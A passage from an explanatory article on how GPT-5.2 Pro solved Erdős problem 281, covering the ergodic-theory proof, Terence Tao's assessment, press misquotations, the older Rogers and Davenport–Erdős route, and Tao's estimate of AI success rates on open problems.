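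Density and measure can differ when there are infinitely many classes. If sets shrink step by step, the measure of what remains at the end is the limit of their measures, but density lacks this property. In the example, the profinite integers that lie outside every class have measure at least 2/3, even though no positive integer is among them. This is possible because the ordinary integers together have measure 0, so a choice of classes can cover all of them and still miss most of the profinite integers. Demangos and Longhi (2024), in *Densities on Dedekind domains, completions and Haar measure*, study more generally when density and measure agree. They take a set in a number system like the integers, add its limit points in the profinite version, and ask when the measure of the result equals the density of the original set.

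The false step in the DeepSeek proof becomes true in the larger system. But the assumption of problem 281 is about ordinary integers, so the proof has to connect the larger system back to them.

### From positive measure to a bad choice

Suppose for some choice *a*, the uncovered profinite integers form a set *U* of positive measure δ. The ordinary integers may all lie outside *U*, as in the example, so the proof shifts the classes.

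Subtracting any profinite integer *x* from the choice changes the remainder for each modulus *n*ᵢ to *a*ᵢ − *x*. An ordinary integer *m* escapes all the new classes exactly when *x* + *m* escapes all the old ones, that is, lies in *U*. Let *S*(*N*, *x*) be the share of the integers from 1 to *N* that escape the new classes. If *x* is random, then *x* + *m* is in *U* with probability δ for each *m*, since shifting does not change measure. The average of *S*(*N*, *x*) over all *x* therefore equals δ for every *N*.

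For each *N*, some *x* must do at least as well as the average, but that *x* could fail for the next *N*. The proof needs a single *x* that works for arbitrarily large *N*. GPT-5.2 Pro obtained one from the pointwise ergodic theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931. The theorem concerns a process that moves points around without changing measure, here the repeated addition of 1. If the process mixes the space well enough, as adding 1 does for the profinite integers, then for almost every starting point the share of time spent in a set tends to the measure of that set. So for almost every *x*, *S*(*N*, *x*) tends to δ as *N* grows. The exceptions have total measure 0 and don't affect the proof, which needs only one good *x*.

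That *x* gives a choice of classes that leaves a set of integers of density δ uncovered. By assumption, no choice leaves a set of positive density uncovered, so δ must be 0. Therefore, for every choice, the share of integers left uncovered by the first *k* classes tends to 0 as *k* grows.

For example, when the moduli are 4, 16, 64, 256, …, *x* can be the profinite integer with remainders 2, 10, 42, 170, …. The shift subtracts *x* from the earlier choice of remainders, which removed the integers one by one.

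| Modulus | Remainder, one-by-one choice | Remainder, shifted choice | Remainder, all-zero choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 64 | 3 | 25 | 0 |
| 256 | 4 | 90 | 0 |
| Uncovered in the end | nothing | at least 2/3 | 3/4 |

The one-by-one choice and the shifted choice leave the same share of integers uncovered at every finite stage, but their classes begin in different places. In the one-by-one choice, the class for 256 already contains the number 4, long before a class that sparse would normally have a member, and such early members eventually remove everything. In the shifted choice, each class has its first positive member about a third of the way to its modulus. Up to a large *N*, only about log *N* classes have any members, and together they cover at most *N*/3 + O(log *N*) integers. At least 2/3 of the integers are therefore never covered. Subtracting an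 ordinary integer would not have helped, because it would only have moved the early members a few places.

According to Okonkwo, Tao described this part of the argument as a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle. Hillel Furstenberg introduced the principle in the 1970s to turn questions about the density of sets of integers into questions about measure in a space with a shift. He used it to reprove Endre Szemerédi's theorem that every set of integers of positive density contains arithmetic progressions of any length. Tao noted that the AI's version relied more heavily on Birkhoff's theorem than such arguments usually do.

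### One *k* for every choice

At this point the proof gives a *k* for each choice, but the problem requires a single *k* that works for all of them. Convergence at every point does not generally guarantee this. For example, the powers *x*, *x*², *x*³, … tend to 0 whenever 0 ≤ *x* < 1, but every power is still above 1/2 for *x* close enough to 1.

Dini's theorem gives conditions under which this cannot happen. If a sequence of continuous functions on a compact space decreases to 0 at every point, it does so uniformly, meaning that for any ε > 0, the functions are all below ε everywhere after some step. Here each point of the space is a complete choice *a*, and the *k*-th function gives the uncovered density after the first *k* classes. This density cannot increase with *k*, because adding a class never uncovers anything. The *k*-th function is also continuous, because it depends only on the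 choices for the first *k* moduli.

The space is compact because each modulus offers only finitely many classes. Suppose that for every *k*, some choice of the first *k* classes leaves at least ε uncovered, and call such a finite choice bad. Shortening a bad choice gives another bad choice, since removing classes cannot shrink the uncovered part. There are infinitely many bad choices but only *n*₁ options for the first class, so at least one option begins infinitely many of them. Among the bad choices that begin with that option, some option for the second class again occurs infinitely often, and so on. The result is one infinite choice that leaves at least ε uncovered at every stage, which the previous step ruled out. So there is some *k* for which every choice of the first *k* classes leaves less than ε uncovered.

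So some *k* has no bad choices, and the answer to Erdős and Graham's question is yes. The proof works by contradiction and gives no estimate of how large *k* must be for a general list, though for the primes it can be calculated from the product formula.

DeepSeek's model had used the same compactness argument in the opposite order. It first produced the infinite choice and then tried to use it directly to contradict the assumption. With the shift added, its proof would have been correct. Another proof of the theorem uses a result of C. A. Rogers and doesn't need the shift. Kucheriaviy (2026) extended Rogers’ result to other number systems in *An Analogue of Rogers’ Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*.

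### The prompt, the transcript and the checks

According to Hüseynzadə (2026), in *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem*, Somani founded Eclipse, a platform for scaling the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He made his ChatGPT conversation public, and people who opened it reported that he had contributed only the text of the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro reasoned for 41 minutes and returned the whole proof in a single reply, without the second prompt used for problem 728. The argument appears on Bloom's site with a note that credits Somani "using ChatGPT".

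Problem 281 is therefore a clearer example of an autonomous solution than problem 728. The public transcript is also better evidence than an announcement, because anyone can see that Somani gave no hints.

The proof was written in ordinary mathematical prose. Neither the transcript nor the early discussion on Bloom's site mentioned Lean, so for the first days people and AI models had to check the proof by reading it. Okonkwo reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro approved the argument, and that a researcher ran GPT-5.2 Pro on it repeatedly to look for weaknesses. These runs turned up one possible gap, in the second step, and a suggestion for avoiding it with Fatou's lemma. That step was presumably the one that used Birkhoff's theorem, since Fatou's lemma can replace that theorem.

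By Fatou's lemma, a standard tool of measure theory, the average of the lower limits of functions that are never negative is at most the lower limit of their averages. The reverse can fail, and Tao, who had just taught a graduate course in measure theory, objected that the suggested shortcut had the inequality the wrong way round. Applied to the uncovered share *S*(*N*, *x*), the lemma shows only that the average lower limit is at most δ, which doesn't help because it would also be true if the lower limit were 0 for every *x*.

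Closer inspection showed that the shortcut applied the lemma to the covered share, 1 − *S*(*N*, *x*), whose average is 1 − δ. The lower limit of the covered share is then at most 1 − δ on average. The upper limit of the uncovered share is therefore at least δ on average, so for some *x* the uncovered share reaches δ or comes arbitrarily close to it for arbitrarily large *N*. This is impossible for a set of density 0, so the contradiction follows as before. This form of the lemma, called the reverse Fatou lemma, also requires the functions to have an upper bound, which holds here because the shares never exceed 1.

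The shortcut makes the proof more elementary because it replaces Birkhoff's theorem with Fatou's lemma, which is much less deep and appears early in any measure theory course. The result is slightly weaker, since it gives an upper limit instead of a true density, but it is enough for the contradiction.

These arguments are hard to check by eye. Even a reader who knew the lemma very well suspected an error that turned out not to exist. Mistakes in interchanging limits are the main risk throughout this proof, and Tao specifically praised GPT-5.2 Pro for avoiding them. Another model's approval is weaker support. Gemini approved the proof, which is correct, but Opus judged the same proof equivalent to one with a fatal gap.

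Tao also checked the result by translating the proof out of ergodic theory. Okonkwo says Tao replaced Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published in 1930, and the argument still held. For a fixed choice, the uncovered densities decrease towards a limit, so after enough moduli the remaining classes can newly cover only a small share of the integers at any later stage. Those newly covered integers could still crowd together just where one starts counting. By the inequality, however, few starting points are followed by a stretch, of any length, in which such a sparse set is much denser than it should be. In the example with 4, 16, 64, …, the number 1 is one of these rare bad starting points. Most others avoid the crowding, and moving to one of them has the same effect as the profinite shift. A compactness argument then combines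 the good starting points for successive stages into one choice.

A Lean formalisation was made later with Aristotle and Gemini. Its statement matches the problem only if it introduces *k* before the choice of classes. In the reverse order, *k* could differ for each choice, and Lean would also accept a proof of that weaker theorem, which needs no compactness argument.

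## Tao's first verdict on the proof

Tao first assessed the proof on 17 and 18 January 2026 in the thread for problem 281 on Bloom's site, before anyone there knew of an older way to solve the problem. He began with "Very nice!" and then said that "the avoidance of errors" had impressed him more than the method.

### Limits and quantifiers

Tao meant errors with limits and with quantifiers, which he called the main pitfall of this problem. The DeepSeek model's proof contains the error with limits. Quantifiers are the "for every" and "there exists" of a mathematical statement, and their order matters. Everybody in a town may have a key to their own front door, but that doesn't mean one key opens every door. In problem 281, the corresponding mistake is to find a *k* for each choice of classes and then assume that the same *k* works for all of them.

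A wrong interchange of limits may take up only half a line, and it looks just like a correct one because the same step is valid in many other settings. Tao thought that earlier generations of language models "would almost certainly have fumbled these delicate issues", though this was an expert's expectation rather than a test result. The DeepSeek model's failure on the same prompt is consistent with his view, but one failure by another company's model is weak evidence about OpenAI's older models. One success also doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 Pro would get these steps right.

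Nobody had yet checked the proof of problem 281 in Lean, so Tao was judging the text as the model had written it, without repairs like those Aristotle had made to the proof of problem 728.

### What "such" refers to

Tao then added the proof to the wiki as a Section 1 result and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance of such, to date". Grammatically, "such" can only refer to a Section 1 result, meaning an AI-generated result on a problem with no earlier solution known. Tao was therefore comparing how clearly the proof and the other entries belonged in that section, which doesn't depend on how hard the problems were.

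Tao had few earlier AI solutions to compare the proof with. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Pro cracks 729th Erdős problem in major AI reasoning leap*, which mistakes the problem's number for a count, reported that problems 728 and 729 were both labelled "Full solution (Lean)" in January and credited to GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. Problem 401, which AI systems solved at about the same time as 729, was presumably listed with them. Since the full proof of 728 dates from 6 January, Tao's "to date" covered less than two weeks of full autonomous solutions.

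Other well-known candidates had more obvious defects. Somani had also given problem 397 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* presented the result as a milestone and reported that Tao had accepted the proof. But problem 397 already had a known counterexample and an Olympiad precedent. Aristotle had settled only an easier version of problem 124.

Tao's remark does not explain why he ranked 281 above 728. The likely reasons come from comparing the two cases as they stood on 17 January:

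| | Problem 728 | Problem 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Forum users had to reconstruct it | Bloom's page already stated it precisely |
| Prompts | Two, with the forum's objection in between | One |
| Evidence that the AI supplied the ideas | Barreto's account, which Tao vouched for | A public transcript |
| Known earlier work | Similar results with similar proofs | Partial results, but no similar proof |
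| Checking | Lean | People and AI models read the prose |

Problem 281 comes out ahead on everything except the checking, so Tao probably used "unambiguous" to mean that nobody needed to argue about what the question was, who had supplied the ideas, or how much of the answer was already in print. He is unlikely to have meant that this proof was the most certain to be correct, because the Lean proofs would have ranked higher by that standard.

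With problem 728, people had to argue about all three. After Pomerance showed that his 2015 methods also solve it, Tao posted an update defending the AI solution as "the first to explicitly address this problem", but added that this was partly because the original formulation had been poor. Problem 281 did not at first seem to need such a defence.

Tao's "perhaps" qualifies the ranking, not the belief that 281 had no earlier solution. The wiki's definition already allows for that uncertainty by referring only to known solutions. The belief was the weakest part of the case for Section 1 because it rested on people having searched and found nothing, and a reader disproved it soon afterwards by finding the older route.

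### Difficulty and the choice of tools

In the same thread, Tao considered the problem "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist", although working out how to transfer it to ergodic theory would take some thought. Combinatorial ergodic theorists prove facts about sets of whole numbers by studying processes that move points around a space, as Furstenberg did.

But the people who had looked at problem 281 seemed to Tao to be mainly experts in other subjects, probabilistic combinatorics and covering congruences. Probabilistic combinatorics includes methods for proving that an object exists by showing that a random choice has some chance of producing it. Covering congruences are congruence classes that together include every integer. For example, every integer is even, a multiple of 3, or in one of the classes 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6 and 7 mod 12.

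Erdős worked on covering congruences for decades. One of his best-known questions was whether finitely many congruence classes with different moduli can cover all the integers when the smallest modulus is arbitrarily large. In 2015 Bob Hough proved that they cannot, using the Lovász local lemma, a tool from probabilistic combinatorics. Problem 281 looks related, because it also concerns how much a collection of classes leaves uncovered.

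Tao thought this resemblance could have misled Erdős and Graham. They knew the methods for covering congruences well, and these looked relevant but turned out not to be what the problem needed. He was sure they also knew Birkhoff's theorem, about how often a moving point visits a region, and the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which can replace it in the proof. But they would not have instinctively used either on a problem like this. Because of what Tao called "a mismatch of tools", they may have thought the problem harder than it was.

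The proof makes this explanation plausible. Much of the difficulty in work on covering congruences comes from how classes overlap when their moduli share factors. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof uses only a few general facts, chiefly that each modulus has finitely many classes and that shifting all the classes in a permitted choice gives another permitted choice, and it never calculates an overlap. A specialist who began by trying to control the overlaps would have taken on a hard task that the proof avoids.

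If Tao was right, we can infer little about the problem's difficulty from the 45 years since 1980. Decades of failed attempts by ergodic theorists would suggest that it was hard, but if they had hardly seen it, one of them might have been able to solve it in a few days. By the wiki's rule of thumb, an Erdős problem may well be among the easier ones if the literature states it only once and contains little follow-up work. But nobody keeps a register of failed attempts, and Tao wrote only that "it seems" the wrong specialists had looked at this one.

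Tao also made his estimate with a complete proof in front of him, and a problem nearly always looks easier once someone has found the right method. He is also unusually comfortable with this kind of mathematics. In 2004 he and Ben Green proved that the prime numbers contain arithmetic progressions of every finite length, partly by adapting ideas from ergodic theory. He did allow that the transfer would take "some thought", and it was a real obstacle, since the DeepSeek model never found the shift.

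Problem 281 was therefore probably easy for a different reason from 728. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 728 with a method that a number theorist had already used on nearly the same question. For 281, it found that a standard method from a neighbouring field applied. A language model is trained on extensive writing from both fields and does not default to the tools of one, which may be an advantage on problems that fall between specialties. One example is too few to establish that, but it suggests looking for others among such problems.

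### From the forum to the press

Somani announced the proof on X, where Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, shared the news on 18 January. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* (2026), Brockman included Tao's remark in his post and said that nobody had identified an earlier solution. Brockman also predicted a "wild year" for mathematics.

Somani, a software engineer and former quantitative researcher, had been in the news a few days earlier. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reproduced a TechCrunch report in which he said he wanted a baseline for when language models could solve open problems and when they struggled. According to the report, the model thought for 15 minutes and the proof was formalised. These details almost certainly refer to problem 397, since GPT-5.2 Pro took 41 minutes on problem 281.

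Tao's "such" is unclear without his sentence about the wiki, so anyone who quoted the remark alone had to complete it. Blockchain.News added "AI independently solving an open mathematical problem". This kept "perhaps" but extended Tao's comparison from wiki entries to all the open problems that AI had ever solved. "Independently" was the outlet's word, and Tao's closest phrase was "more or less autonomously", which he had written ten days earlier about problem 728. The outlet also wrote that the model had solved 281 "without any prior human solutions", a much stronger claim than that nobody had found one.

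A second Blockchain.News item presented the proof as news for cryptocurrency traders. It listed several AI-related tokens to watch, including TAO, which is unrelated to Terence Tao.

The Decoder was more careful. It kept "perhaps" and added Tao's warning that failures seldom become public. But its short item ended by saying that the first autonomous solution Tao had confirmed dated from 4 January. That solution was to problem 728, which the item does not name, and the item leaves out "more or less". The date is also that of Barreto's partial result, two days before the full proof. A reader could easily take Tao's comments on the two problems for a single judgement. The Decoder's earlier report on 728, *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, quoted the full phrase, but its subheading said the model cracked the problem "on its own".

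In a 19 January article, Hüseynzadə quoted Tao as calling the solution "one of the clearest examples" of AI solving an open problem. The quotation drops Tao's "perhaps" but also weakens "the most unambiguous" to "one of the clearest", so the two changes partly offset each other. The larger problem is that the article combined this early verdict with Tao's later observation that the proof differed from previous work, without mentioning that he made that observation while moving 281 out of Section 1. Hüseynzadə also credited two earlier solutions to Aristotle alone, whereas headlines had credited only GPT-5.2 Pro.

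Okonkwo dropped "perhaps" as well, and wrote that Tao had described the proof as the clearest "first-of-its-kind" result. Tao did not describe it that way in his comment. Most likely, somebody translated "Section 1 result" into another language as something like "result of the first kind", and the meaning changed when the phrase was translated back into English.

Problems 281 and 728 still appeared together long after January. heise's *Creative solution*, an article about a later AI proof, mentioned the October 2025 affair and then cited both problems as evidence that AI really could solve Erdős problems. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a new proof for each, but only 281 turned out to follow from theorems published decades earlier.

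## The older proof and the change of category

KoishiChan, the forum user who had looked for an earlier solution to problem 728 and found none, pointed out the older route on the thread for problem 281. A little-known theorem of the British mathematician C. A. Rogers reduces the question to a second result, about multiples. Tao followed the references and traced the second result to a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős. He then moved the problem to Section 2 of the wiki. On 19 January 2026, two days after Somani's prompt, he published a blog post titled *Rogers' theorem on sieving*.

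### The worst choice of classes

For a finite list of moduli, the share of the integers left uncovered can depend on which residue classes are chosen. By Rogers' theorem, this share is largest when every residue is 0, in which case the covered integers are the multiples of at least one modulus.

The moduli 4 and 6 show the effect. With both residues 0, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 6 overlap in the multiples of 12, so together they cover 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/3 of the integers and leave 2/3. The classes 0 mod 4 and 1 mod 6 don't overlap, because one contains only even numbers and the other only odd ones, so they cover 5/12 and leave 7/12. Any other choice of residues leaves 2/3 if they have the same parity and 7/12 if they don't.

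The case of two moduli is always this easy. As Kucheriaviy notes, two residue classes are either disjoint or overlap exactly as much as the corresponding sets of multiples, so residues of 0 give the largest overlap. With three or more moduli, a change that reduces one overlap may increase another, so this argument is not enough to prove the theorem.

In his post, Tao restates the theorem for finite cyclic groups, which behave like the remainders on division by a fixed number. He proves it by compression, moving the residues towards 0 in stages and checking that no stage increases the covered share. The proof can proceed one prime at a time.

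Let *Q* be the least common multiple of the moduli, which is 12 for 4 and 6. It is enough to count covered remainders mod *Q*. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a remainder mod 12 amounts to a remainder mod 4 and a remainder mod 3. The classes split in the same way. For example, the class 1 mod 6 consists of the odd numbers that are 1 mod 3.

Now pick a prime *p* and change every class so that its condition at *p* becomes "remainder 0", leaving its conditions at the other primes alone. Sort the remainders mod *Q* into bundles whose members differ only at *p*. A class can cover members of a bundle only if the bundle meets its conditions at the other primes, and the change at *p* does not affect which classes these are. Before the change, these classes together covered at least as much of the bundle as the largest of them did alone. After it, their conditions are "divisible by *p*", "divisible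 by *p*²" and so on, and each of these sets contains the next, so together they cover exactly as much as the largest. The number of covered members in each bundle has therefore not increased. Repeating the change for every prime makes all the residues 0.

The classes 0 mod 4 and 1 mod 6 initially cover five remainders mod 12 (0, 1, 4, 7 and 8). The change at 2 turns 1 mod 6 into 4 mod 6, which reduces the covered remainders to four (0, 4, 8 and 10). The change at 3 then turns 4 mod 6 into 0 mod 6, which still leaves four covered (0, 4, 6 and 8).

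The nesting is essential. Consider points (*x*, *y*) with whole-number coordinates, and three sets: the points with *x* even, those with *y* even, and those with *x* + *y* even. These sets cover every point, since two odd numbers have an even sum. Replacing "*y* even" with "*y* odd" leaves the points with *x* odd and *y* even uncovered, which is a quarter of the grid. So the all-zero choice is the best at covering here, rather than the worst. None of the three sets contains another, although all involve only the prime 2. This is the smallest case of an example that Kucheriaviy uses to work out in which number systems Rogers' theorem holds.

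Kucheriaviy's own proof has a slip at this point. It counts the covered remainders separately at each prime and multiplies the results. For the multiples of 4 and 6, this gives 2 × 3 = 6 covered remainders out of 12, but there are only 4. The lemma is still true, and working bundle by bundle proves it.

### What Davenport and Erdős proved

Once all the residues are 0, the question is about multiples. Let *d*ₖ be the density of the integers that are multiples of at least one of the first *k* moduli. These densities can only increase with *k*, so they approach a limit *D*. The multiples of the whole infinite list may have no density at all, although it is natural to expect them to have density *D*.

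To see how, take every whole number from *N* + 1 to 2*N* as a modulus. Each of these numbers is a multiple of itself, so at least half the integers up to 2*N* are covered. Yet the density of all their multiples tends to 0 as *N* grows, which follows from early work of Erdős cited by Filaseta, Ford and colleagues in *Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences*. So one can combine blocks of moduli, each much further out than the last, and keep *D* below 1%, even though at least half the integers up to the end of each block are covered. Abram Besicovitch had shown in the 1930s that sets of multiples can fail to have a density.

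Davenport and Erdős proved that the lower limit of the covered share is always *D*. In the example, the share repeatedly rises to a half and falls back to nearly *D*. They also proved that *D* is the logarithmic density of the multiples, an average in which each integer *m* has weight 1/*m*. Their 1936 proof used a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood about infinite series, and in 1951 they published an elementary proof.

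Problem 281 needs only the consequence that *D* = 1 if the multiples of the whole list have density 1. A short proof of this starts with a random positive integer *m*, chosen with probability proportional to 1/*m*ˢ for a fixed number *s* greater than 1. The chance that *m* is a multiple of *d* is then 1/*d*ˢ, and divisibility by powers of one prime is independent of divisibility by powers of another.

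1. As *s* falls towards 1, the chance 1/*p*^(*js*) that *m* is divisible by *p*ʲ rises, for every prime *p* and every exponent *j*. More prime factors can only help *m* to be a multiple of one of the first *k* moduli, so the chance of that rises too. Its limit is the ordinary density *d*ₖ. For every *s* above 1, the chance is therefore at most *d*ₖ, and so at most *D*.
2. Keep *s* fixed and let *k* grow. The chance that *m* is a multiple of any modulus in the whole list is also at most *D*. Here the interchange of limits is safe because these chances come from a true probability distribution on the positive integers, which density is not.
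3. If the multiples have density 1, the chance in step 2 tends to 1 as *s* falls to 1. Since it never exceeds *D*, we get *D* = 1.

The argument cannot work for other residues. In the earlier example with the moduli 4, 16, 64, … and the remainders 1, 2, 3, …, the chance in step 2 is 1, but the covered densities at the finite stages never exceed 1/3. The first step fails because an extra prime factor can take a number out of a class such as 1 mod 4.

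Restricting the removed classes to 0 makes a difference in a related question on Bloom's site, which asks whether the uncovered set always has a logarithmic density when one may remove any collection of classes for each modulus. Bloom credited Davenport and Erdős with settling the case where only the class 0 is removed, and labelled the general problem open.

### The two theorems together

Problem 281 assumes that every choice of congruence classes leaves a set of density 0 uncovered. This includes the choice with all residues 0, so the multiples of the moduli have density 1. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, the share of integers left uncovered by the multiples of the first *k* moduli tends to 0 as *k* grows. For any ε > 0, this share is therefore below ε for some *k*. By Rogers' theorem, no other choice of classes for the same *k* moduli leaves a larger share uncovered, so this *k* works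 for every choice, as Erdős and Graham asked.

This argument uses the assumption only once, for the choice of residues that are all 0, and so proves more than the question required. If the multiples of the moduli have density 1, then every other choice also covers almost all integers. Number theorists had long called such a list of moduli a Behrend sequence. The argument also shows that the best *k* for a given ε is the first one that works when all the residues are 0.

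GPT-5.2 Pro's proof takes a very different path.

| | GPT-5.2 Pro's proof | Older route |
|---|---|---|
| Main tools | Haar measure, Birkhoff's theorem, compactness | Rogers' theorem, Davenport–Erdős theorem |
| Choice for which the assumption is used | An unspecified shift of a bad choice | All residues 0 |
| How one *k* comes to serve every choice | Dini's theorem | The all-zero choice is the worst |
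| Information about *k* | Only that it exists | The *k* that works for all residues 0 |

The older proof is shorter and gives a stronger result for whole numbers. The AI's method should extend to points on a grid, where Rogers' theorem fails, because the few general facts it relies on also hold there and ergodic theorems exist for shifts in two directions.

KoishiChan's discovery also complicates Tao's suggestion that a mismatch of tools had misled Erdős and Graham, because one of Erdős's own theorems provides half of the proof. Controlling the overlaps between classes in the one direction that matters here also takes just half a page, although they look like the hard part.

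### Why nobody had joined them

Rogers did not publish the theorem. Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth covered it in three pages of their 1966 book *Sequences*, noting in a footnote that Rogers had told them about it privately. Tao found only three later works that cited it, from 1996, 2007 and 2008. As far as he could tell, the result was not available online, and he thought this could explain both why so few works cited it and why AI tools failed to find it.

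Filaseta and four colleagues wrote the 2007 paper. One of them was Carl Pomerance, whose methods had anticipated the proof of problem 728. The five were experts on covering congruences, but according to Tao they did not know of Rogers' theorem when they wrote the paper. The French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum told them about it, and they thank him in the acknowledgements.

Such experts could manage without Rogers' theorem partly because it gives the largest possible uncovered share of the integers, and they mostly need the smallest, which determines whether some classes can cover all the integers. The two can be very far apart. Filaseta and colleagues consider all the moduli between *N* and a slightly higher power of *N*. When *N* is large, residues of 0 leave most of the integers uncovered, but a careful choice of residues leaves almost none uncovered.

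Tao emailed Tenenbaum about problem 281. Tenenbaum speculated that somebody had altered the formulation of the problem "in some way". That had happened with problem 124, and the suspicion is understandable because a specialist in sets of multiples would see that the printed question follows easily from a theorem Erdős had helped to prove. Tao leaned towards a simpler explanation, that Rogers' result was not as widely known as it deserved to be. He had not known it before KoishiChan found it. He thought it conceivable that Erdős had not recalled it when he and Graham compiled their problems in 1980, even though Halberstam and Roth had used it mainly to simplify the proof of another of Erdős's theorems.

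Problem 278 on Bloom's site supports Tao's explanation. The first part is to find the greatest density that a choice of classes can cover for a finite list of moduli. The second is whether the least density occurs when all the residues are equal. Shifting every class by the same amount does not change the density, so equal residues cover the same density as residues that are all zero, and Rogers' theorem answers the second question. Erdős probably would not have asked it if he had remembered the answer. The problem's number suggests that it comes from the same 1980 collection as 281, though Tenenbaum could still be right about the wording of 281.

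The second question in problem 278 also had a published answer. *Problem #278*, a copy of Bloom's page last verified on 14 January 2026, credits it to R. J. Simpson in 1986. The formula for the least covered density adds the densities of the single classes, subtracts those of the overlaps between two sets of multiples, adds back those of three, and so on. For 4 and 6 this gives 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/12, the same 1/3 as before. Kucheriaviy identifies Simpson's result as a lemma in a paper on exact coverings and confirms that it is equivalent to Rogers' theorem.

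So three days before Somani's prompt, the missing half of the argument was on the same website, three problems away, under another name. The paper by Filaseta and colleagues, which is free to read online, also states Rogers' theorem in its introduction. This weakens the idea that AI tools could not have known the theorem. The searches more likely failed because people and models were looking for a document that answered problem 281, and no known document did. They would have had to recognise that two theorems, neither of which mentions the problem, together answer it.

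### When was problem 281 solved?

When Tao moved the result to Section 2, he added that the new proof was "still rather different" from the one in the literature. Strictly speaking, the literature contained no proof of this statement. Davenport and Erdős had covered infinitely many moduli but only for multiples, and Rogers had covered all choices of classes but only for finitely many moduli. Erdős had published half of the solution ninety years earlier, though some online commenters concluded that he had published all of it and that nobody had bothered to look.

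The other well-known Section 2 result from that winter, problem 333, was simpler to judge because Erdős's 1977 paper had settled the question directly. For problem 281, KoishiChan is the first person known to have combined the two theorems, and did so after GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was public. The AI's proof is therefore the earliest known complete solution.

There is still a good case for the change of category. Both theorems apply exactly as stated, and combining them takes a few sentences and no new idea. Problem 728 required more work, because somebody had to go back to Pomerance's proof after the AI solution and work out how fast the gap could grow. A number theorist who knew both theorems and came across problem 281 would probably have answered it in a remark.

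But every theorem follows from earlier ones, and sometimes the main difficulty is noticing that it does. Erdős knew one half of this argument as well as anyone and had at least a chance to know the other, yet he still thought the question worth printing. If short deductions from known results count as earlier solutions, a problem's status depends on how short the deduction is and on who happens to notice it.

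Feng and colleagues classified one of their own results differently. They say that their system's solution to problem 652 is an immediate reduction to results in the literature, yet they class it as an autonomous resolution, their term for the first correct solution as far as they can tell. Their AI made that reduction itself, whereas for problem 281 GPT-5.2 Pro found a longer proof and a person made the reduction afterwards. It would be odd to give GPT-5.2 Pro more credit if it had found the easier proof.

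The same paper is inconsistent about 281. It appeared on 29 January, after Tao had moved the result, and the team names 281 in the discussion of novelty among the AI results that turned out to be "redundant with the literature". A page later, the team lists 281 under autonomous resolution in a table of fully autonomous results, despite saying that the table leaves out independent rediscoveries. They don't explain why. Perhaps they compiled the table before the older route came to light, or reasoned that two separate theorems are not a solution until someone combines them.

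For the wiki's purposes, Section 2 seems the better place because the statement already followed from published results. Tao's remark about the different proof matters more than the placement for judging what GPT-5.2 Pro did without help. The move did not affect the evidence that the model had worked alone.

### Whether the model had absorbed the answer

The discovery of an older proof also raised the question of where the model's proof came from. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification cannot detect "subconscious plagiarism", because Lean accepts a proof absorbed in training as readily as an original one. The Decoder acknowledged in its report on problem 281 that earlier proofs might have influenced the model's answer.

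The two proofs have almost nothing in common, which is good evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro did not copy from this particular source. The older proof reduces the problem to residues of 0 and then cites a theorem about multiples, and GPT-5.2 Pro did neither. A model that had this short argument available would also seem to have little reason to build a longer one, in which it could get several delicate limits wrong.

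It is weaker evidence against copying in general because, as far as anyone knows, nobody had written the short argument down, so there was no text of it to copy. The more serious possibility is that the training data included an ergodic argument for a similar statement, perhaps in lecture notes or in a paper that never mentions Erdős. Tao recognised the general pattern as a variant of Furstenberg's, and the model must have learned that pattern somewhere. But mathematicians also learn methods from other people's proofs, and nobody calls it plagiarism when they apply one to a new question. The worry about copying would be justified only if the training data already contained this application of the method.

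No such source is known, even though Tao and others on the forum were looking for earlier work at the time. Only OpenAI could search the training data, and a search for matching text would not be enough, because an argument about, say, closed subsets of a compact group could be the same proof without containing the word "congruence".

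## The 1–2% success rate and later tests of it

In January 2026, Tao posted two estimates of about 1–2%, three days apart. One was for the share of open Erdős problems that AI tools could solve, and the other was for how often their attempts succeed.

### The posts of 14 and 17 January

The estimate that AI could solve 1–2% of open Erdős problems with minimal human help comes from the 14 January post on autonomy and difficulty. The Decoder reported it that way in its article, but its list of key points gave the figure as 1–2% of "open mathematical problems", a much broader claim.

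On 17 January, at 18:41 UTC, Tao (2026) recommended a new database that records unsuccessful as well as successful attempts on open problems. He wrote that, judging by the database, the true success rate on Erdős problems was "only on the level of a percentage point or two".

The two figures may differ because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The share of problems it can solve with enough attempts is therefore usually higher than the share it solves with one.

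Somani gave problem 281 to GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day, 17 January. Tao's post does not mention the problem. The post came before Brockman shared the news on 18 January, but the known dates don't show whether Somani had published the proof by 18:41 UTC or whether Tao had seen it. The 1–2% figure should therefore not be read as Tao's comment on that proof.

Tao put the number of open problems at over 600, so even a 1–2% success rate yields roughly 6 to 12 solutions. He called the number of solutions impressively large, but added that they were "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end of the difficulty spectrum". He did not think the median Erdős problem was within reach.

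The results known at the end of January fit Tao's 1–2% range. Feng and colleagues listed eight problems that language models had fully solved on their own and three more that they had partly solved. The eight make up 1.1% of the 700 problems marked open in early December, and all eleven make up 1.6%. Leaving out problem 281 because of the older route changes these percentages little. These results don't independently test Tao's figures, because he already knew of several of them and they came from different systems and users.

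### A database that includes failures

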